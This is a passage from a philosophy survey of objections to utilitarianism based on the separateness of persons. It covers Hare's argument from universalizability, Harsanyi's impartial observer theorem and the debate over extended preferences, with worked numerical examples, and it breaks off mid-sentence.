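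Nozick made a similar objection in the book that contains his account of rights, discussed earlier with Prude and Lewd. He argued that the good of society cannot justify a sacrifice in the way that the good of a patient justifies a painful operation, because no social being exists to enjoy the benefit. There are only individual people, he wrote, and making one of them suffer for the others uses that person. Nozick drew a stronger conclusion than Rawls, and held that the state may not tax the rich to help the poor.

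Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that giving up one person's happiness for another's is very different from giving up one pleasure for another within a single life. Rawls borrows a thought experiment from him in which you are about to split into all the members of a society, each with their own memories and experiences. You will become Jones and also each of the hundred others, but the one who suffers will never feel the others' relief. Rawls admits that it is still unclear what you would choose, but he thinks maximising the total no longer looks like the natural choice, which suggests that merging people into one made it attractive. Nagel later proposed comparing people's claims one pair at a time. This protects Jones, because none of the hundred has as much at stake as he does.

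### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit questioned how deep the separation between people goes. On his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, desires and character traits. An old general may remember capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but have forgotten stealing apples as a boy, which the officer still remembered. The chain makes the boy and the general the same person, but few direct connections may remain between them. If the boy gives something up for the general's benefit, it is therefore a little like giving it up for somebody else.

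In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that this makes the boundaries between people less important, and so makes it more plausible to care more about the total and less about who gets what. But one could also conclude that trade-offs within a life need more justification than we thought, and that we should hesitate to burden a child for the sake of the adult she will become. Parfit's view also leaves a large difference of degree between our relation to our future selves and our relation to other people, since Jones has many direct connections with the man who will leave the dentist's chair tomorrow and almost none with Robinson.

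Alastair Norcross, in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2009), argued that the objection combines the complaint that we shouldn't add up gains and losses to different people with the complaint that people have rights that limit what we may do to them for the benefit of others. The complaint about adding seems to rule out too much. Most critics of utilitarianism would save five strangers rather than one, and would allow fast roads that save many people time even though a few will die on them. The complaint about rights may be justified, but it needs its own defence, since utilitarians already know that people are distinct and disagree about what follows. Norcross's reply works well against the view that separateness alone forbids all trades. It is weaker against Nagel, who allows trades and specifies which ones to make.

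In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell defended a utilitarianism that values each person separately. Someone who wants only a large total treats people's welfare as we treat banknotes. If I lose one ten-pound note and find another, I have no reason to miss the first. But a doctor who can save only one of two patients should feel torn, and should regret the other's death even if she chose rightly. On Chappell's view, each patient's welfare matters in its own right, and the doctor can still do the most good overall. This answers the charge that utilitarians care about people only as containers for happiness. It may not help Jones, however, because a judge who values him separately will still make him suffer for the hundred.

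Rabinowicz thinks that the objection applies mainly to the participant, who actually adopts other people's preferences as his own. Rabinowicz replies that even one person's aims don't always merge. Someone torn between ambition and friendship can't decide just by measuring which desire is stronger. The participant can likewise keep Chris's and Dorothy's preferences apart, as separate dimensions of his own concern. But Rabinowicz concedes that an attempt to reconcile different aims may fail. If the participant can't compare the dimensions, his ranking is incomplete. Rabinowicz's way of respecting the difference between people may therefore rule out a consistent ranking, whereas Chappell's doesn't.

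### Consistency and authority

The merged ranking that Rawls attacks orders outcomes by a sum, so it is consistent even if Jones objects to it. Ranking outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person can be just as consistent, so the choice between the two rankings depends on which one, if either, the people affected have reason to accept.

Pettit (2005), in *Rawls's political ontology*, argues that Rawls is wrong if he thinks that many people can't form a single agent. Clubs and companies often do, although they must be careful how they combine their members' views. Suppose a committee of three will build a bridge only if it is both affordable and safe.

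| | Affordable? | Safe? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but majorities hold that the bridge is affordable, that it is safe, and that it isn't both. To act as one agent, the committee needs another procedure. It could, for example, vote on cost and safety separately and accept whatever conclusion follows. It would then build the bridge, even though Ann and Cara both think it shouldn't.

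Ann and Cara have a reason to go along with this, because they joined the committee and agreed to act on its judgments. Jones has made no such agreement with Robinson or the hundred others. Pettit also doubts that the citizens of a modern state form a single agent, since they are too numerous and too loosely connected. So if the spectator's ranking has authority over Jones, that authority must come from something other than membership of a group. A utilitarian can say it comes from the importance of other people's suffering, which gives Jones a reason to help whether or not he has agreed to. That may be true, but it is a different reason from the one he has for going to the dentist.

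## Hare's argument: making other people's preferences one's own

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the English philosopher R. M. Hare argued that Jones commits himself to an impartial ranking whenever he makes a moral judgment, which would give the ranking authority over him. Hare thought that anyone who makes moral judgments, knows the facts and reasons correctly must weigh other people's preferences as if they were his own. He will then agree with a preference utilitarian, who favours whatever satisfies people's preferences most on the whole. In Hare's view, a person can avoid this conclusion only by making no moral judgments.

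### From three people to one

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, tests the argument on a small conflict. A teacher, whom we'll call Helen, has agreed to meet two students at her department but hasn't fixed a time. The secretary phones her at home to say that the students, John and Mary, are already waiting. It is a beautiful day and Helen would much rather cycle than drive, but the students want her there as soon as possible. Suppose her preference for cycling has a strength of 4, while John's preference against it has a strength of 3 and Mary's 2. The total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell her to drive. We can add these numbers only if different people's preferences can be measured on one scale, which Hare more or less took for granted.

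Hare wanted Helen to reach the same answer by thinking about what "ought" means. On his view, a moral judgment is a prescription that applies to every situation of exactly the same kind, no matter who is in which role. If Helen judges that she ought to cycle, she must also prescribe that the teacher cycle in a situation where Helen herself is John. To find out whether she can accept that, she has to imagine the situation completely, including having John's body, character, beliefs and desires as well as his seat in the department.

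She then needs a principle that Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. According to this principle, if I fully know what I would prefer in some situation, then I now have an equally strong preference about that situation. Helen knows that in John's place she would want the teacher not to cycle, with a strength of 3. So she now wants, equally strongly, for the teacher not to cycle in the case where she is John. Imagining herself in Mary's place gives her another preference against cycling, with a strength of 2.

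Helen now has all three preferences, and Hare thought she could settle the conflict between them as she would a conflict between two wishes of her own. His example was a motorist who can park only by moving a bicycle. If the bicycle is his own, he compares the bother of moving it with the bother of not parking. If it belongs to someone else, and he has fully imagined being that person, he has the owner's preference as well as his own and can compare them in the same way. Helen compares her three preferences this way, gets −1, and drives.

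Helen is a participant rather than a spectator, because she takes on the students' preferences instead of just wishing them well. But she takes on each student's preferences only for the imagined case in which she is that student.

### Whether knowing a preference means sharing it

Hare's argument for Conditional Reflection started with suffering. Someone who is suffering wants it to stop, and Hare thought I can't fully grasp that I would suffer in some situation without now wanting to be spared that suffering. Elstein (2013), who defends Hare's theory in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, finds this claim somewhat plausible for suffering but much less so for preferences in general.

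Hare also appealed to the word "I", holding that to call someone "I" is partly to endorse what that person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates this with Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. On this view, if I suppose that I am Napoleon, I thereby prescribe, for that imagined case and other things being equal, that Napoleon win. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, objects that this conflicts with what Hare wrote elsewhere. Hare had agreed with the philosopher John Searle that someone who says "if this is good, then …" isn't commending anything, because "good" occurs there only in a supposition. "If I were Napoleon, I would want to win" is also a supposition, so by Hare's own standard the speaker isn't prescribing anything.

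The principle has clear counterexamples even if we set aside the theory about "I". If I were a sadist, I would want to hurt people. I can know this without now wanting to hurt people if I become a sadist, and I probably want somebody to stop me if that happens. Rabinowicz suggests that the principle may describe how an ideally self-confident person would think, rather than a truth about what words mean. It would then cover only preferences that a person doesn't already regard as corrupt or irrational.

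Elstein adds milder cases. If I were a willing heroin addict, I would want heroin, and if I wrongly believed crisps were healthy, I would want a lot of them. If I liked strawberry ice cream best but had mixed up the tubs, I would ask for the one containing chocolate. I now want to get the strawberry in that case, because I know about the mistake. Elstein therefore restricts the principle to preferences that match a person's interests, and corrects the others for errors of fact and reasoning. We would want treatment for the sadist, as we would for the addict. If nothing could cure the sadist, Elstein thinks his desires should count for something, though they would hardly ever outweigh his victims'.

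The restricted principle also leaves out preferences about matters that don't affect a person's own interests. If I cared deeply about Venice, I would want it to survive, but I needn't now want it to survive in the event that I come to care about it. For the same reason, Dorothy's objection to domino towers would not count, and Chris could build them. This is close to Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences and has the same drawback. Whoever applies either proposal must first decide what is good for people, whereas Hare had promised that knowing their preferences would be enough.

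A further difficulty is that a person keeps his own external preferences even if nobody else has to adopt them. Hare discussed a fanatic who wants everybody to listen to Wagner, whether they like it or not. The fanatic counts this preference when he decides what to do, and everyone else leaves it out. Two people who know the same facts could then rank the same options differently, so neither could stand in for the other as an impartial judge. Elstein replies that the fanatic must ask whether he would treat his preference as a reason if he were in other people's places. He would rightly ignore it there, so he can't consistently treat it as a reason in his own place.

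None of this affects Helen, since it is perfectly reasonable for John and Mary to dislike waiting. Her difficulty comes at the next step.

### Three preferences that never meet

The philosophers G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed that Helen's preferences don't conflict. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

| Situation | Helen's preference about cycling |
|---|---|
| The actual one, in which she is the teacher | +4 |
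| An imagined one, in which she is John | −3 |
| An imagined one, in which she is Mary | −2 |

If she gets on her bicycle, she satisfies her preference about the actual situation and frustrates neither of the others, because she isn't John or Mary. She is like someone who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't. Those wishes are for different things, but she never has to weigh them against each other. The comparison with the motorist who has his own bicycle was misleading because both of his wishes concern the same parking space on the same afternoon.

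Elstein thinks Schueler overlooked a step in Hare's argument. For Hare, a moral judgment has to be the same for every role, so Helen can't stop at a list with a plus and two minuses. She can try extending her preference for cycling to the imagined cases and see whether she still holds it there.

Hare's argument works when only two people are involved. Suppose only John is waiting. Helen extends her +4 to the case in which she is John, where it outweighs his −3. She can then prescribe cycling for both roles, and a utilitarian agrees, since 4 − 3 = +1. If John's preference had been stronger than hers, she could have extended his instead.

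With both students waiting, the method gives the wrong answer by utilitarian standards. Helen's +4 outweighs −3 in the case where she is John and −2 in the case where she is Mary, so she concludes that she ought to cycle, although the total is −1. John's and Mary's preferences together would outweigh hers, but they never appear in the same situation. The method can also reject an action with a positive total. If two people favour an action with strength 4 each and a third opposes it with strength 5, the opponent wins although the total is +3.

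In effect, the person with the strongest preference decides. Someone who agrees with Nagel that we should compare people's claims one pair at a time might welcome that, because neither student has as much at stake as Helen. But with more than two options, this way of deciding can produce a circular ranking.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
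| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Person 1 prefers A to B by 4, while the other two prefer B to A by only 2 each. Person 1's preference is the strongest, so A ranks above B. In the same way, person 2 puts B above C, and person 3 puts C above A. These rankings form a cycle, whereas adding up the numbers gives a consistent three-way tie. So when Hare's method for two people is applied to more, it misses the utilitarian answer and can fail to produce a ranking at all.

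### Taking turns, or pretending not to know

In Persson's example, a motorist wants to park where two cyclists want to leave their bicycles. Hare replied in 1989 by suggesting that the motorist could imagine a single world in which the situation repeats, so that he is first the motorist, then one cyclist, then the other. This resembles C. I. Lewis's idea of living through everybody's life in turn. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds two faults with Hare's suggestion. First, Hare allowed long gaps between the episodes, during which the original people no longer exist, and many philosophers deny that anyone could survive a gap with no physical or mental continuity. Second, even if someone could, the three preferences would concern three different occasions and so still wouldn't conflict, whereas the motorist wanted to know what to do on one occasion.

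Persson's own remedy was to pretend not to know which situation is real, a device Harsanyi had already used. Helen treats the three situations as equally likely and calculates the expected value of cycling as (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so she drives. The pretence closes the gap because all three preferences now apply to the same choice.

But Helen knows who she is, and this method makes her ignore it. Hare wanted to show that reason and knowledge of the facts lead to utilitarianism, and Persson admitted that making people ignore some of what they know fits badly with that aim. Rabinowicz calls the problem "pretence in, pretence out". If Helen only pretends to accept a premise, she has no reason to accept the conclusion in earnest, but she would actually have to get into the car. He also doubts that she could keep up the pretence while deciding, because someone choosing whether to cycle can't at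 the same time suppose that she may be one of the people waiting.

### Changing one's preferences as little as possible

In 1996, Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair that involves no pretence. Helen starts with the list (+4, −3, −2) and needs one with the same number for every role, (*x*, *x*, *x*). Rabinowicz and Strömberg borrow the principle of changing no more than necessary from the theory of belief revision. So she should choose the *x* that makes the new list as close as possible to the old one.

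If distance on these lists works as it does in ordinary space, she has to minimise the sum of the squared changes. That sum is smallest when the changes up and down cancel out, so that (4 − *x*) + (−3 − *x*) + (−2 − *x*) = 0. The solution is *x* = −1/3, the average of the three preferences, so Helen drives. When there are many options, each gets the average of the preferences for it, so the ranking can't be circular.

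But there are other ways to measure distance, and they can change the answer even in this example.

| What Helen minimises | Her new preference | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the squared changes | −1/3 | Drives |
| The sum of the changes | −2 | Drives |
| The largest single change | +1/2 | Cycles |

Minimising the plain sum of the changes gives the middle preference of the three. Even if Helen wanted to cycle with a strength of 400, she would still have to drive, just as if the three had voted. With only two people, this measure gives no definite answer, because if their preferences are +3 and −2, every number in between is equally close. Minimising the largest change puts Helen halfway between the two extremes, +4 and −3. She would then cycle even if fifty more students were waiting, as long as none of them minded more than John.

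All three measures treat the roles alike, so impartiality doesn't favour any of them. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the squares should be right. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern that nobody should have to give up too much, and utilitarians aren't supposed to care about that. Elstein's reason for using squares is that when our own wishes conflict, we let a strong wish count in proportion to its strength, and squaring extends this practice to several people. This fairly describes how one person decides, but Rawls disputed that a group should decide in the same way, so Hare's argument can't simply assume it.

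It is also unclear why Helen should change her preferences as little as possible. A person who gives up a belief loses something she takes to be true, which is a reason not to give up more beliefs than she must. That reason doesn't apply to preferences, which aren't true or false, at least on Hare's view. Rabinowicz suggests that large changes of preference may just be harder to bring about, but that is a weak basis for a theory of what is right.

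### Whether there was a gap at all

The philosopher Zeno Vendler thought that if Helen imagines being John in every respect, she is imagining the actual meeting as John sees it, not a different world in which somebody called Helen sits where John sits. Her three preferences then concern the same bicycle ride, so they conflict, and she can balance them as Hare said.

Rabinowicz finds this view of imagination attractive but thinks it hurts Hare's argument more than it helps. Conditional Reflection is plausible because people care about themselves, including what would happen to them in other circumstances. But if Helen only pictures John's experience, John is the one who would be kept waiting, so her concern for herself gives her no reason to take on his preference. Hare therefore faces a dilemma. If Helen imagines herself in another situation, she may acquire a preference, but it doesn't conflict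 with her wish to cycle. If she imagines John's view of the actual situation, a preference like his would conflict with her wish, but she needn't acquire it.

Hare insisted that he might have been Napoleon, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would differ from this one, though not in any of its general features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is possible. It would be more sensible to say that we can imagine what being Napoleon was like, and that doing so may leave us with mixed feelings about Waterloo, but not with a preference as strong as Napoleon's own.

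Elstein tries to escape the dilemma by distinguishing a world from the points of view within it, such as Helen's and John's views of the meeting. Elstein argues that self-concern attaches to points of view, so Helen can have a preference about occupying John's even though nothing else about the world would change. This makes the argument coherent again. But self-concern as we know it is concern for one person throughout her life, and it is hard to see why Helen's should extend to a point of view that has only ever been John's.

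### Treating each preference as a reason

Elstein also proposes a way to close the original gap, which Rabinowicz now prefers to his own. Hare applied the requirement of sameness across roles at the end, to Helen's final judgment, whereas Elstein applies it earlier, to each preference separately. Helen extends all three preferences to all three situations, so that she has preferences of +4, −3 and −2 about each situation, including the actual one. These preferences now conflict, and she balances them to get −1 in every role.

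At this stage, each of her judgments about whether to cycle covers only one consideration. The teacher would enjoy it, which counts in favor of cycling, and John and Mary would each mind, which counts against it. Philosophers call such judgments *pro tanto*. They can all be true together, like the points for and against buying a house, so she does not have to accept both that she ought to cycle and that she ought not to.

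Rabinowicz asks what entitles Helen to extend each preference before she has reached a moral judgment. Elstein answers that counting a preference as a moral reason is already a moral judgment, so it must hold whichever role she occupies. This is a good answer, and it brings in everyone's preferences without pretence or any measure of distance. But it doesn't establish that Helen should add them up. She could accept all three reasons, compare her own with John's and then with Mary's, and cycle because hers is stronger each time. She could also prescribe this procedure for every role. Adding would be natural if all three preferences were really hers, but two of them belong to the students, so Rawls's objection still applies.

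Imagining herself in everyone's place can show Helen what each person wants and stop her from favouring her own role. But she still needs a rule for settling the conflict, and several rules treat all the roles alike.

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a weaker version of the argument. He is unsure whether Conditional Reflection holds for preferences, and relies instead on what people would prescribe if they judged values correctly. For example, if someone has learned to think too little of herself, Daskal would have us give her interests the weight she would give them if she recognised her own worth. This avoids the trouble with the sadist, but two judges who disagree about values may also disagree about what a person would prescribe if she judged them correctly. Daskal accepts that his version doesn't lead to utilitarianism on its own, but he thinks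 it limits which moral judgments a person can make and could form part of a longer argument for utilitarianism.

Hare's earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963) shows how such a limit can work without any adding up. Suppose Ann owes Ben money, Ben owes Cara money, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. Ben may want to imprison Ann. But if he says that he ought to, he must also accept that Cara ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to do. Even if Ben owed nothing, he would have to accept that he ought to be imprisoned if he were Ann. Hare admitted at the time that a person could escape this argument if he was so convinced that debtors deserve prison that he would sincerely accept it for himself.

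## Harsanyi's observer who might turn out to be anyone

Persson was borrowing an idea of Harsanyi's when he had Helen pretend not to know who she was. In 1953 Harsanyi suggested that someone judging how to run a society should suppose she has an equal chance of becoming each person in it. She can then consult her own interests without favouring anyone.

The economist William Vickrey had suggested much the same in 1945. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) distinguishes the two proposals by what the observer doesn't know. Vickrey's observer keeps her own tastes but doesn't know what income she will have, like an immigrant choosing between countries before she has found a job. In Harsanyi's version, from 1955 onwards, she doesn't know what tastes she will have either. Mongin thinks Vickrey's observer isn't impartial enough for a moral judgment, because she judges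 every life by her own tastes. For example, if she loves crowds, she will think a hermit's life is terrible even if the hermit likes it.

### From an equal chance to an average

Suppose a town must decide whether to hold concerts in its park, and the decision affects only Ann, who wants them, and Ben, who wants quiet. Each option is a gamble for the observer. If the town holds concerts, she has a 50% chance of being Ann with concerts and a 50% chance of being Ben with concerts. If it doesn't, she has the same chances of being Ann or Ben without them.

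Harsanyi makes two assumptions about how she compares these gambles. The first is that her preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so she can give each life a utility, from 0 for the worst she is considering to 1 for the best. The second, the *principle of acceptance*, is that when she imagines being a person, she adopts that person's preferences. She must therefore give being Ann a higher utility with concerts than without, and do the reverse for Ben.

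| | Being Ann | Being Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With concerts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Without concerts | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The expected utility of the concerts is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.2, or 0.55. Without them it is 0.5, so the observer favours concerts. In a society of *n* people, she has a 1/*n* chance of being each person, so the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of the lives people lead under it. This is the impartial observer theorem. As long as the number of people is fixed, ranking options by average utility gives the same result as ranking them by total utility.

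Harsanyi's 1955 theorem left the weights on people's utilities undetermined, whereas here they are equal. The difference is that the observer has an *extended preference*, a preference between being one person in one situation and being someone else in a different situation. She would rather be Ann with concerts (0.9) than Ben without them (0.6). Neither Ann's nor Ben's ordinary preferences contain this comparison. Without it, the observer couldn't put their utilities on one scale and average them.

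Some of these comparisons are difficult. Mongin recalls Sen's example of a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu. On one reading, the observer must judge whether it is worse to eat pork as a believing Muslim or beef as a believing Hindu. The principle of acceptance does not help, because each believer compares only his own situations.

### Whether the chances should be equal

Mongin finds two steps in Harsanyi's argument for equal chances. The first goes from impartiality to ignorance, since someone who doesn't know who she is can't favour herself. The second goes from ignorance to equal probabilities, using the principle, associated with Laplace, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Many statisticians reject that principle, and Rawls objected that the observer has no objective grounds for thinking her chances equal.

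If we allow each observer her own probabilities of being each person, they become the weights in her sum. An observer who uses the numbers above but thinks she is 70% likely to be Ben values the concerts at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and quiet at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so she prefers quiet. Mongin proves that we could discover such weights by comparing her choices between gambles with stated odds of becoming each person with her choices between social arrangements with no stated odds. The weights are then no longer arbitrary, but it is hard to see why Ben should count for more just because an observer thinks she is more likely to be him.

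We could instead defend equal chances as a way of treating people equally. Mongin replies that this assumes much of what the theorem was supposed to prove. He is right, but a defender of Harsanyi could accept the point, since most people find equal treatment more plausible than Laplace's principle.

### Being born and taking risks

Harsanyi's observer treats a gamble over who she will be the same way as a gamble she faces once she is a particular person. In 2010 the economists Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra showed how much Harsanyi's result depends on this assumption.

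In the earlier case, a good, a middling and a bad life are each worth the same to Ann as to Ben, but Ben needs an 80% chance of the good life to match the middling one and Ann needs only 50%. Suppose an observer agrees that each life is worth the same to both. By the principle of acceptance, she should prefer being Ann facing a coin toss between the good life and the bad one to being Ben facing it, because only Ben finds the toss worse than the middling life. But if von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to every gamble, she must be indifferent, because heads gives her the good life and tails the bad one in either case, and she thinks these lives are equally good whoever leads them. Harsanyi's observer therefore can't think that all three lives are worth the same to both people.

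Grant and his colleagues allow her to think so. Their observer uses Harsanyi's reasoning for the gamble over who she will be. For the risks people face in their lives, she converts each person's own expected utility to a common scale, in a way that can differ from person to person. In this example, she can leave Ann's numbers unchanged and convert Ben's 0.8 for the middling life to 0.5. She then averages the converted numbers.

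Such an observer can also care about fair chances, as Diamond thought a group should. Suppose she takes the square root of each person's expected utility before averaging. In Diamond's example, where only one of two people can have something worth 1, giving it to Ann scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. With a coin toss, each person's expected utility is 0.5, so the average of the square roots is about 0.71 and she prefers the toss.

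If the observer must treat both kinds of gamble alike, the result is Harsanyi's plain average again. His claim that the "great lottery of life" had already given Ann and Ben equal chances is therefore one of the assumptions that lead to utilitarianism. An observer can reject it and still be impartial and respect everyone's preferences.

### Why every observer must have the same preferences

Suppose a second observer assigns the same utilities as the first, except that she gives being Ann with concerts 0.7 instead of 0.9. The concerts now average 0.45, against 0.5 for quiet, so she opposes them. Both observers assume an equal chance of being Ann or Ben and accept what each of them prefers, yet they reach opposite conclusions. Mongin shows that Harsanyi's other assumptions lead to this result if observers' extended preferences can differ. Each observer ranks options by the average of the utilities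 that she herself assigns to other people's lives. Mongin calls this the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem.

Harsanyi thought that observers would agree if they knew enough. People's tastes have causes, such as their genes and upbringing, and the psychological laws that connect those causes with tastes are the same for everyone. If Ann and Ben seem to disagree about which of two lives they would rather lead, he thought, the descriptions of those lives are incomplete and should include whatever would cause a person leading each life to have the tastes that go with it. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued similarly that if we put everything that makes people's preferences differ into the things they are comparing, they will have nothing left to disagree about. Harsanyi admitted that psychology was nowhere near able to provide such descriptions, but thought that only this ignorance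 prevented agreement.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. One of his examples is a person whose preferences between comfort and excitement depend on her age. Suppose that at age *t* she ranks combinations of the two by

*t*/100 × log(comfort) + (1 − *t*/100) × log(excitement).

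With 100 units of comfort, 10 of excitement and logarithms to base 10, the formula gives 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50. We can multiply it by 100/*t* without changing how she ranks comfort and excitement at any age, and it then gives 6 at age 20 and 3 at age 50. Both versions describe what she wants at each age, so we can't infer from the numbers which age she would rather be. In the same way, we could use perfect psychological laws to work out what a person with a certain upbringing wants, but not to derive a preference, shared by everyone, between having that upbringing and having another.

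Broome would rather be an academic, even on an academic's pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He accepts that he wouldn't care much about that if he were a financial adviser, but his academic values still affect him when he thinks about lives in which he wouldn't have them. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Broome calls it a "fantasy" to suppose that a person escapes the influence of a cause by thinking about it.

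Mongin adds that even perfect predictions wouldn't produce agreement. Every observer might predict that a banker with expensive tastes gets more satisfaction from life than a cheerful, poor shoemaker, and some might still rather be the shoemaker. When Harsanyi defends his claim in detail, he switches from preferences to amounts of utility, about which informed observers could well agree. If those amounts measure well-being, we can compare people's well-being directly. But then the argument no longer relies on an observer's preferences, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is about preferences, can't justify taking the average.

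Broome finds a second argument for agreement in Harsanyi and Arrow. If I had all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for me as it is for her. The same goes for you. If each of us prefers what would be better for us, we must have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything except the assumption that we prefer what would be better for us. He thinks it could hold at most for rational and well-informed people, and he doubts even that. Lives contain different kinds of goods, and no objective scale ranks every amount of knowledge against every amount of luxury, so two people can weigh these goods differently without either being mistaken. This is convincing for the academic and the financial adviser, though it leaves room for agreement about lives that differ more.

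### Whether anyone could have been Cleopatra

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, raises the more basic objection that an observer can't always become the other person, even in imagination. Suppose Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare lives that Cleopatra and Shakespeare might have led. Sue could have been a queen or a playwright, but plausibly nobody born centuries earlier could have been Sue. If so, she couldn't have ruled ancient Egypt or written *Hamlet*, and Harsanyi is asking her to choose between two lives she couldn't have led. Hare had a similar difficulty when he insisted that he might have been Napoleon.

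Adler considers several ways to avoid this problem. Sue could leave out the traits she couldn't have had, but those traits may affect how well a life goes, and she may still find it hard to imagine having many of the others. She could treat "I am Cleopatra" as make-believe, but people want different things from stories than from life. Sue might prefer a story about a drug addict who is killed just as she resolves to recover over one about a contented accountant. Or we could suppose that she has amnesia and really doesn't know who she is. But then she also wouldn't know whether her preferences came from, say, her parents' indoctrination, which a well-informed person should know.

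Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that the idea of being someone else makes sense without any of these devices. They borrow David Lewis's example of a madman called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume, so a belief about oneself is different from a belief about a person with a certain name. Preferences can differ in the same way. People also often have preferences about things they know won't happen, as when someone who knows she will stay ill still prefers to be well. Sue can therefore prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare without forgetting who she is or wanting Sue Dean to be Cleopatra, which is impossible. This seems to answer the charge that extended preferences make no sense.

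Adler has another objection, which doesn't depend on whether one person could have been another. In an example that Gandjour (2024) quotes in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. A completely impartial observer may not care which of the five she is, because the distribution of income is the same in each case. But the person with $100,000 is surely better off than the person with $20,000, other things being equal. So an extended preference that someone holds for moral reasons may be no guide to well-being.

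Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. The spectator cares about Cleopatra and asks what she herself wants for Cleopatra's sake, instead of imagining that she is Cleopatra. In the same way, a parent can want things for a child without imagining being the child. This avoids the problem about identity and excludes preferences that have nothing to do with how well the person's life goes.

Gandjour objects that sympathy leads to a dilemma. If the spectator wants whatever Cleopatra wants, she will rank Cleopatra's possible lives as an empathetic observer would. If she sometimes overrules Cleopatra, Adler needs a theory of when she may, and Gandjour thinks he hasn't provided one.

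Comparisons between two people are harder still. A spectator can rank Cleopatra's possible lives out of sympathy for her, and Shakespeare's out of sympathy for him. According to Greaves and Lederman, Adler compares one of her lives with one of Shakespeare's by relying on the spectator's judgment about which person is better off. They object that this judgment is a belief, whereas the purpose of extended preferences was to derive comparisons between people from what people prefer. If the spectator already has beliefs about who is better off, we need some other account of what makes them true.

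### Combining the observers

Unlike Harsanyi, Adler doesn't expect spectators to agree. He derives comparisons of well-being from many spectators, so their extended preferences have to be combined. In an earlier book, he proposed that one life is at least as good as another only if every spectator ranks it at least as high.

Greaves and Lederman show that hardly any lives can be compared under this rule. If just one informed and rational person thinks education is bad for people, a life with more education is neither better than nor as good as an otherwise similar life with less. The same goes for health, wealth, pleasure and achievement. In any medium-sized country, for almost every pair of lives, at least two people will disagree about which is better. Including every preference that somebody could rationally have makes even fewer lives comparable, because if it is rational to prefer one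 life to another, the opposite preference is probably rational too. But Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and Greaves and Lederman think that a theory on which nearly everybody's well-being is incomparable has failed.

They call a rule "spineless" if it gives every person a veto over every comparison, so that one life can't count as better than another if anyone prefers the other. They then prove that finding a better rule is hard. Suppose a rule meets these conditions:

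- It respects unanimity, as the Pareto condition requires.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- The rule works for a wide enough range of extended preferences.
- It treats people alike. Ann's preferences may count for more when we compare her own possible lives, but then Ben's must count for more when we compare his.

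Any such rule is spineless. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's, but it doesn't require the combined ranking to compare every pair of lives. As in Gibbard's result, the first four conditions guarantee an oligarchy in which each member has a veto. Since the rule also treats everyone alike, the oligarchy must include everyone.

Considering preferences between gambles as well doesn't help as long as independence is required, for the reason Sen gave in 1970. Greaves and Lederman also reject limiting the rule to the preferences people actually have, because what makes one life better than another should still depend on preferences if those preferences change. They dislike replacing the third condition with a requirement that there be no cycles. One life could then be better than a second, and the second better than a third, while the first was no better than the third.

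They recommend giving up independence. Voting theorists defend it as a protection against manipulation, but that defense doesn't apply here. The question is how facts about well-being depend on what people prefer, and those facts don't change when someone lies about her preferences.

This doesn't mean that every rule without independence is suitable. The Borda rule relies on a life's position in each person's ranking. But if positions are that informative, we could compare people without extended preferences, for example by supposing that Ann with her third choice is as well off as Ben with his. Greaves and Lederman find the Kemeny–Young rule more promising. For every possible ranking, it counts how often the ranking reverses someone's preference between two options, then picks the ranking with the fewest reversals. For Condorcet's three voters, it produces a three-way tie, because the rankings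 A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B have four reversals each, while the other three strict rankings have five. Greaves and Lederman would want a version that also used strengths of preference, but they don't have one.

### Why Greaves and Lederman think the programme fails

Even if somebody found a good rule, Greaves and Lederman wouldn't expect extended preferences to explain how people's well-being compares. Their main reason concerns the principle of acceptance. Suppose that Ann and Ben would now each like concerts for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ann without concerts than Ben with them, and would rather be Ben without concerts than Ann with them. If we respect each person's preference about their own life and also respect unanimous extended preferences, we get a circle:

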